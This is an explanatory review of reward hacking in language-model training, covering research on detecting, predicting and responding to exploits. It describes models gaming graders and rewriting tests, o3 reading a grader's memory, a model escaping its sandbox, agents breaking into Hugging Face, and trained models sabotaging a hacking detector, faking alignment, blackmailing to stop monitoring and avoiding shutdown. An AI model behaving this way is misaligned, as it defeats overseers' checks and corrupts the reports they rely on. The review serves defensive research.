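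The models certainly opened the files, but they may not have intended to cheat, because the note in the folder explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid opening them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The rates measured with an explicit warning are therefore better evidence of cheating than those measured without one.

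The log also doesn't record other exploits, so its rates are a lower bound. How often a model exploits one loophole doesn't predict how often it exploits another. The researchers gave four of the models impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the instructions, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of them. On another benchmark, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

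These were tests of finished models. In a training run, a developer should put the planted files in separate test tasks that don't affect the policy's updates. Otherwise, a policy that copies a planted solution earns the reward and learns to look for more solutions to copy.

### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The detectors described so far work only once an exploit has appeared. EleutherAI tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to sample. It fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on examples of exploits that contained no reasoning. When the donor was then allowed to reason, its reasoning often led to exploits. EleutherAI gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, let the model continue from there, and counted the exploits that resulted.

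This makes exploits much more common than they would be otherwise, so the count needs a correction. If $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, $p$ is its probability under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the donor, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt produces an exploit and 0 if not, the estimated exploit rate over $m$ attempts is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

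If the donor is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write an opening, each exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of an exploit. EleutherAI checked the estimates by sampling the original model directly at successive checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
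| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were up to 100,000 times too low, and a later one exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The donor's openings discuss cheating from the start, but most early exploits arose without any such reasoning, so the method missed the most likely way for them to occur. It can't yet provide the propensities a developer needs to calculate exposure.

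The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. It measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that an exploit that emerged ranks above one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.90, and 1.00 with one more checkpoint. With openings written by Claude, it was 0.27 and 0.52.

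This result is promising, but the test was easy. It had only 16 cases, and just two of the ten negatives came from the model trained on exploits, so the method mainly had to distinguish that model from models trained on other data. The models were also trained by imitating examples. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs, where the policy may find exploits that nobody is tracking.

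### What evaluators found in frontier models

Outsiders rarely see a frontier model's training, but they can test the finished model for habits that training may have rewarded. METR found that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because models could read the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder.

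In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. o3 was asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the same kind of instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%. Impossible tasks make detection simple because no honest attempt can pass, but they don't show how often a model cheats on ordinary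 work.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead reports that monitoring found unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure excludes whatever the monitor missed, and it can't be compared with the rates on impossible tasks because most ordinary requests give a model little reason to cheat. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this as low severity.

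OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI then built a test based on a July 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get a benchmark's answer key. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

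An observed failure rate of zero is stronger evidence when the attempts are many and varied. As with reading rollouts, 300 attempts without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%. A model that recognizes the test may also behave differently elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify how the test relates to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The card also tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded.

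## What a model learns from rewarded exploits beyond the task

A policy that learns to pass coding tests by adding a `conftest.py` file may have learned only that trick, or it may have become more likely to exploit graders in general. Both would earn the same reward in that environment. GRPO reinforces any reasoning about cheating along with the exploit. It does this by changing weights the model also uses for other tasks, so rewarding an exploit can change the model's behavior in very different environments.

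Training can teach a model a general behavior rather than a narrow one. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared narrow and general versions of misaligned behavior. A model could learn the narrow version if the researchers added a KL penalty, but the general version fit the training data better and was more robust to perturbations.

### From one exploit to another

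*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where hacking is easy to measure. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57. It returns two files, one with its expression and one with the function that checks it, and earns the reward if the check passes. It can cheat by rewriting the check to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers kept the original problem, so they knew exactly which rewarded rollouts had solved it.

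Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. Hacks that passed the check made up about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or fewer than 200.

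Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the o4-mini examples first made others vulnerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a hacking rate near zero, started exploiting the check within 100 steps, and ended up hacking 96% of the time. In a repeat run with the hacks removed from the examples, its rate stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack even with the contaminated examples, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

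The number of hacks rewarded at each training step helps explain how so few examples could matter. Each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each. If hacks were as common in the fine-tuned policy's rollouts as in its fine-tuning examples, training would have rewarded about three per step, close to the rate for the boast that took over first in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

The habit also carried over to other coding tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few tests and used a language-model monitor to check the solutions that passed them for cheating. The share it flagged rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached 10% to 14% across the three models.

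Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had nearly always replaced the checking function on the arithmetic task, but on HumanEval the models wrote programs that returned the answers to the visible tests. This change suggests a disposition to exploit the check more than a memorized trick. However, the two tasks were similar. In both, the model was asked for the same pair of files and told that only passing the check would count. The monitor's judgments also didn't always match those of human reviewers.

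How far hacking spreads also depends on the model family. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some kinds of coding exploit and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models hacked more on the unfamiliar exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

### From hacking to sabotage

More worryingly, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

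In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about several exploits, either through synthetic documents added to its training data or through hints in the prompt. One exploit ended the program with a success code before any test ran. Another returned an object that evaluates as equal to whatever a test compares it with. The researchers then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable.

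The model's scores on the misalignment tests rose at the same point in training that it learned to hack. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Its training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

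Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the hacking, using more varied prompts in safety training, and telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable. With the last remedy, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Hacking alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, which also depended on what the model had been told about hacking.

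The study shows that this can happen in realistic environments, but not how often it would happen if nobody told the model about the exploits.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never did. They measured misalignment partly by testing whether the model would frame a colleague for a securities violation or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Permitting hacking in the training prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that hadn't learned to hack.

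Reward hacking can also spread beyond the training tasks without reinforcement learning. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of gaming the grader on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. GPT-4.1 then gamed new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. It also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown.

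Newer models respond less consistently to the same data. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on this data, and all three learned to game metrics. They then asked the models unrelated open-ended questions, using a prompt that called for reward hacking. Qwen3.6's share of misaligned answers rose from 12% before fine-tuning to 30% after, while Gemma 4's hardly changed (11.8% to 12.7%) and OLMo 3.1 gave no misaligned answers either time.

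### Giving permission in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting means permitting or requesting a bad behavior during training, then removing the instruction afterwards. If the prompt permits tampering with tests, a rewarded exploit is an example of following instructions, whereas the same exploit would be an example of breaking rules if the prompt forbade it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists wordings that range from "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that describing hacking as misaligned made the misalignment worse.

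In a simpler example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, though often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so there was less pressure to change the model's general behavior.

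*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward that the training data imply for output $y$ to request $x$ under an ordinary prompt $C_0$. If the same data come with a prompt $C_s$ that requests the behavior, the reward left for training to explain is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.1% under the ordinary prompt and 50% when the prompt requests it. Making it certain means raising its log-probability by 6.9 in the first case but only 0.7 in the second. The prompt does about nine tenths of the work, so the weights have to change much less.

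That calculation assumes a fixed set of outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own rollouts, so a prompt that permits an exploit also makes the policy more likely to use it. Jose and Stastny point out that hacking can then become established sooner. Inoculation changes what the policy learns from hacking, but it doesn't make the training reward more accurate.

Inoculation can also reduce the hacking itself once the instruction is removed. In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones. With two of the four wordings, it did better than before training even though every training example was a hack,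 probably because the examples also taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so a difference between training and test prompts can't alone explain the result.

In four other comparisons, wordings that drew more bad behavior from the original model tended to work better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But the wordings still worked on Qwen2-7B, even though none of them had made the original model hack. They may have made hacks slightly more likely but still too rare to appear in a sample, or the explanation may be incomplete.

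Permission to hack seems to work only when it is given in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach it in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack will change its other behavior.

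### Misalignment that appears only with certain prompts

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models looked aligned on standard questions, but the training instruction brought the misalignment back, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues didn't test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal state was a better predictor than similarity in wording of which prompts would bring a behavior back, so a developer who searches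 only for similar wording will miss some of them.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. The Anthropic model likewise behaved well in chats but not in agentic tasks.

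The risk from a repeated instruction may be smaller for reward hacking. Africa and Holmes inoculated Qwen3.6 while training it on the *School of Reward Hacks* data, with some clean examples added. When they later repeated the instruction, 14.7% of answers were misaligned, not much above the original model's 12.0%. The rate fell to 1.6% when they replaced the instruction with a specially trained token, which they removed before deployment so that users couldn't type it.

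Developers already use inoculation despite these gaps. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why hacking sometimes doesn't spread

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's finding have had less clear results. One outside replication got OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS models to reward hack, but misalignment varied between models and runs and appeared mostly in two of the tests. Jose and Stastny note that the replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

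Another group trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of exploitable coding environments without telling them about any exploits. Both models began to reward hack frequently, including in some environments not used in training, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero.

| Experiment | Models | How the model met the exploits | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
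| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model | Documents or hints, then reinforcement learning | Strong |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints or documents, then reinforcement learning | Clear |
| Outside replication | OLMo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents or hints, then reinforcement learning | Inconsistent |
| Training without hints | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Found during reinforcement learning | Almost none |
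| Africa and Holmes | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 | Fine-tuning on examples | Only in Qwen |

Model size doesn't explain the differences between models. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to cheat where the harm was minor made it cheat more where the harm was serious, and the effect was larger than in GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no broader misalignment, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was among the most misaligned in the outside replication.

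There is better evidence that the effect beyond the task depends on whether an exploit reads as cheating, because inoculation changes little except how the prompt describes the exploit. This explanation would also suggest that learning to write ordinary bugs, like those that Zhang's leaky tests rewarded, is less likely to affect a model's other behavior, though Zhang measured only coding accuracy. But whether an exploit reads as cheating can't be the whole explanation. The group that trained GPT-OSS-120B without hints later added a prompt calling hacking profoundly unsafe, and the model kept hacking without becoming more misaligned elsewhere. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training on answers that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

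How the exploit entered the data may also matter. Documents and hints present reward hacking as a named concept, which the model may already associate with bad behavior. A policy that finds exploits by trial and error may learn a collection of separate tricks, especially if its environments require many different ones. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so they weren't simply immune. But the experiments also differed in their environments, exploits and training settings. Testing this explanation would require training the same model in the same environments, both with and without telling it about the exploits.

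## Choosing a response when an exploit is found

A developer who finds an exploit during training can cut the flagged rollout's reward, leave the rollout or its whole task out of training, or repair the grader so that the exploit stops working. The best choice depends largely on how often the exploit detector is wrong.

### What a flag does to the rest of the group

Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group earn the reward, and the detector flags one of them. Each response gives the two rollouts these advantages:

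| Response | Flagged rollout | Other rewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Penalize (reward set to 0) | −0.35 | 2.47 |
| Leave the rollout out | No update | 2.27 |
| Repair the grader | 1.62 | 1.62 |

If the flagged rollout is an exploit and the other is legitimate, a penalty does what the developer wants. If both are exploits and the detector missed one, penalizing the flagged rollout raises the missed exploit's advantage from 1.62 to 2.47, because the missed exploit is then the only success in the group. Excluding the flagged rollout has almost the same effect. If both are legitimate, the flag is a false alarm, and a penalty trains the policy away from a right answer, while excluding the rollout only loses a training example.

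A repair changes only later rewards, so training still reinforces a correctly flagged exploit once more. After the repair, every exploit that relies on the same flaw fails, including those the detector missed. A false alarm does no harm unless it leads to a bad repair.

Leaving out a whole task whenever one response is flagged increases the effect of false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest successes and a group contains eight of them, the task has a 34% chance of being left out each time it comes up.

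### The three responses compared

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tested all three on the same coding tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest and 3,000 hacking examples, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 software repositories. The repositories had eight kinds of planted flaw, such as tests that the policy could edit. Each trained model then made eight attempts at each of 120 held-out tasks, which also had exploitable graders. The researchers used a checker that played no part in training to determine which attempts had really succeeded.

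All runs in this table used the same detector, which looked at what the code did when it ran, such as reading files it didn't need. Hacking in training is the average rate over all 160 steps.

| Response | Hacking in training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Solved in one try | Solved in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| Penalize flagged rollouts | 0.14% | 0% | 16.0% | 38.3% |
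| Leave out flagged rollouts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Leave out flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 9.6% | 21.7% |
| Repair each task separately | 0.30% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 44.2% |
| Repair and copy to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0% | 19.7% | 46.7% |

Leaving out flagged tasks was no better than doing nothing. It removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55, and hacking still rose sharply, starting at step 57 instead of step 72. Hard tasks are especially likely to be removed, because exploits outcompete honest attempts on those tasks first.

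Penalties also nearly ended hacking, so the main advantage of repair was that the model learned to solve more tasks. The detector penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as exploits, including correct programs that exceeded its time limit. Leaving out flagged rollouts avoided penalizing valid solutions, but 18.2% of groups then had no differences in reward to learn from.

#### Three gates for a repair

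When the detector flags a rollout, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gets up to three tries to write a repair. The repair takes effect only if it passes three gates:

1. The task description, function signatures and existing scored tests are intact.
2. The flagged exploit now fails.
3. The reference solution still passes, along with earlier rollouts that passed without a flag.

The second and third gates together catch false alarms. If the flagged rollout is a valid solution, a repair that rejects it should also reject the reference solution. The detector raised 448 false alarms in the two repair runs, and the gates blocked every resulting repair.

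Lu and colleagues prove that this must happen if all valid solutions give the same results on the tests. That assumption fails when tests enforce details of one solution, as many in SWE-bench do. A repair could then reject an unusual but correct solution and still pass all three gates.

Repairing weak tests requires a different kind of detector, because a program that handles only the tested inputs doesn't touch any forbidden files. On one task, the policy's program returned 1 for every input one less than a power of two. This is correct for 3 and 7, the only such inputs in the tests, but wrong for 15. Lu and colleagues ran passing programs on new inputs and added tests when the programs disagreed. On 32 tasks with weak tests, this cut hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. Held-out success in eight tries was 35.0%, compared with 31.7% without repairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

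#### How strong the evidence is

The comparison used one training run per condition, so its statistical tests account for variation between tasks but not between runs. Even with variation between runs ignored, the difference between repair (46.7%) and leaving out flagged rollouts (40.0%) was only just significant. The large gap between these two methods and doing nothing is much more reliable.

The detector's checks and the repair model's tools also closely matched the planted flaws. A developer facing unfamiliar flaws would probably do worse, although the detector caught every use of two kinds of flaw that weren't in the training tasks.

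### How the ranking depends on the detector

An earlier benchmark compared penalties, screening (leaving out flagged rollouts) and inoculation prompting, which permits the exploit during training. It also used Qwen3-4B on coding problems the model could pass by replacing the function that runs the tests. Without any intervention, the trained model replaced the function 79% of the time.

With a perfect detector, penalties cut hacking to about 0%, and screening cut it to 0.9%. The resulting models solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented hacking better, but screening preserved slightly more coding ability (2.3 percentage points at the same detector accuracy). Hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Inoculation gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

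These results agree with Lu and colleagues' findings that an accurate detector makes both penalties and screening effective, and that screening reduces task success less. When the detector misses more hacking, penalties work better. However, the benchmark had only three runs per setting, which tended to end with either almost no hacking or a great deal of it.

Wong and colleagues later used the same model and loophole with ten runs per setting. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose the monitor gives the right verdict with probability $a$, a flag costs $\lambda$ points, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are

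$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - a\lambda \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - (1-a)\lambda$$

The honest attempt earns more when

$$(2a-1)\,\lambda > 3(1-p)$$

With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, an exploit earns 0.8 on average. Honest attempts earn an average of 1.25 if 35% of them succeed, but only 0.8 if 20% succeed. The same monitor and penalty can therefore deter exploits on easier problems but not on harder ones. With a 70% accurate monitor, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter exploits on the harder problems.

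The experiments only partly fit this. *hacktrace* (2026) tested penalties from a monitor of the policy's internal states and found that strong penalties suppressed shortcuts but weak ones didn't. In the earlier benchmark, however, hacking broke out in only one penalty run, and that run used a 90% accurate detector, not a 70% accurate one.

A larger penalty isn't always safer. At the strongest penalty setting Wong and colleagues tried, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Making the problems easier was less risky. Without a monitor, hacking became dominant in every run on problems the model initially solved 20% of the time, but in only 60% of runs on problems it initially solved 49% of the time.

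The formula also assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Realistic monitors did worse than simulated ones with similar or lower accuracy, because the policy learned to exploit their weaknesses. Most runs that used a realistic monitor to penalize rollouts still ended in hacking. Penalties based on a model's stated reasoning can also lose their value as training goes on.

Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor reads internal activations, and using a more capable model when the monitor is a judge. They also recommend easier problems and a threshold that catches more exploits but also raises more false alarms. When they applied this advice to a biography-writing task, a judge reduced hallucination by 86 percentage points, but an activation monitor reduced it by only 9. No method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, and they write that better monitoring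 "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

Penalties look best when code can detect the exploit exactly. On the arithmetic task of Khalifa and colleagues, every exploit required editing a protected part of the files, which a simple file comparison can detect. Penalizing such edits brought hacking below 20% while correct answers kept increasing. A strict warning in the prompt also suppressed hacking, but correct answers fell to zero. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data worked best, and the model then solved about 78% of problems.

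### Which flaws to repair first

*SimHack* (2026) identifies reviewing and repairing tasks as a bottleneck even after a developer detects hacks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest starting with wrong answers that the policy gives and the grader accepts on many prompts.

In one experiment, a tiny model was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When the wrong answer was different for each problem, exploits fell from about 13% of rewarded answers to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, exploits rose to 16% and accuracy reached only 84%, although the number of grader errors was the same.

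The difference arises because the problems share the model's weights. When the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on others, and when the grader accepts it, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. In one comparison, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The model was small enough that the probability of every answer could be computed exactly, so the mechanism is clear, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models. The 16% figure also depended heavily on one of the ten runs.

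This fits the contrast between Zhang's leaky tests and the trigger word "python", and it supports copying a repair to every task with the same flaw. Lu and colleagues wrote only 11 repairs and copied them to similar repositories, which secured all 256.

Developers can use another response until a repair takes effect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained on large numbers of agent tasks, describes setting the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before computing each group's advantages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes leaving confirmed hacks out of training. Both developers also use the hacks they find to tighten the environments. Acting only on confirmed hacks reduces false alarms, but it misses any exploit that reviewers can't confirm.

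A repaired flaw can return when someone edits the task. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) therefore proposes shipping each task with two honest solutions that must earn the full reward and a set of scripted cheats that must earn nothing. Each newly found exploit becomes another scripted cheat and leads to a new version of the task.

### KL penalties, stopping early and going back

A KL penalty needs no detector, but it is a weak defense against exploits. Li and colleagues point out that the ideal policy under such a penalty raises the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. Suppose the original policy gives a right answer to a prompt 20% of the time and an exploit 5% of the time. If both earn the same reward, exploits make up a fifth of the rewarded outputs at any penalty strength. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so that share can rise or fall.

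In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty delayed the takeoff of hacking only from step 72 to step 83, and held-out success in eight tries was 22.5%. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models in coding environments with exploits described in the prompt. They tried no KL penalty and two penalty strengths, and all four models learned to hack under most of these settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a learned grader, and KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent hacking there either.

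Stopping early works only if the developer has an independent measure of success. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), success in held-out environments fell late in training under all four rewards tested, while training success stayed high. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps with 100 held-out runs and kept the best checkpoint. At a 90% success rate, 100 runs have a standard error of 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints may be due to chance. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned with a better grader.

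Repairing the grader late in training may not stop the policy from hacking where exploits still work. Lu and colleagues started one run from a checkpoint that hacked in 88.3% of its training rollouts. Repairing the graders brought that rate to zero within two steps. But after 80 steps, the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts at held-out tasks with unrepaired graders, and it solved only 25.8% of those tasks in eight tries.

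It is therefore safer to repair the grader and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, which is similar to the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The developer should also check that checkpoint for the exploit, since a policy can learn it from fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning starts. If that happened, the developer has to go back further and clean the data.

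Small delays in repair matter less. When Lu and colleagues made each repair take effect 20 or 50 steps late, hacking stayed near zero, and held-out success was 45.0% with the 20-step delay and 39.2% with the 50-step delay. Both delays were shorter than the 72 steps hacking took to spread without intervention, so these results don't show that a developer can wait until an exploit is common.

### Reward design as institutional design

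One view is that designing rewards is like designing a legal system, which has to keep working even though people look for loopholes and any judge can be wrong. Like the Qwen Team's argument for rebuilding graders, it implies that no single repair is final. On this view, the reason is that developers can't describe every acceptable and unacceptable outcome in advance, and a stronger policy can search more of the cases they left out.

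One proposal based on the legal comparison is to let a policy appeal when a task is impossible or a grader is wrong, so that cheating isn't its only route to a reward. A separate, more capable grader would review the appeal, and people would decide the hardest cases. Graders would also keep records of past exploits, and random audits would check unflagged rollouts.

Each new channel can also be exploited. If an appeal could only help, a policy would appeal every failure. One remedy is to require evidence that the grader can check, such as the name of a missing file, along with the policy's estimate $q$ of the probability that the appeal will succeed. The policy then receives a penalty of $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the appeal fails, an estimate of 90% gives a penalty of 0.81, while an estimate of 20% gives only 0.04. This rewards accurate estimates,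 but the policy also needs a reason to appeal when it should, so the developer would have to include some tasks known to be impossible.

No experiment has tested the full system, and it would be excessive for a checker that compares two integers. Some of its parts have better support. The validation gates of Lu and colleagues work somewhat like an appeal, since a false alarm can't change the grader if the change would make valid solutions fail. But even a system with several levels of review relies on a final judge that can make mistakes, and a policy that could tamper with the computers running the graders could bypass every level.
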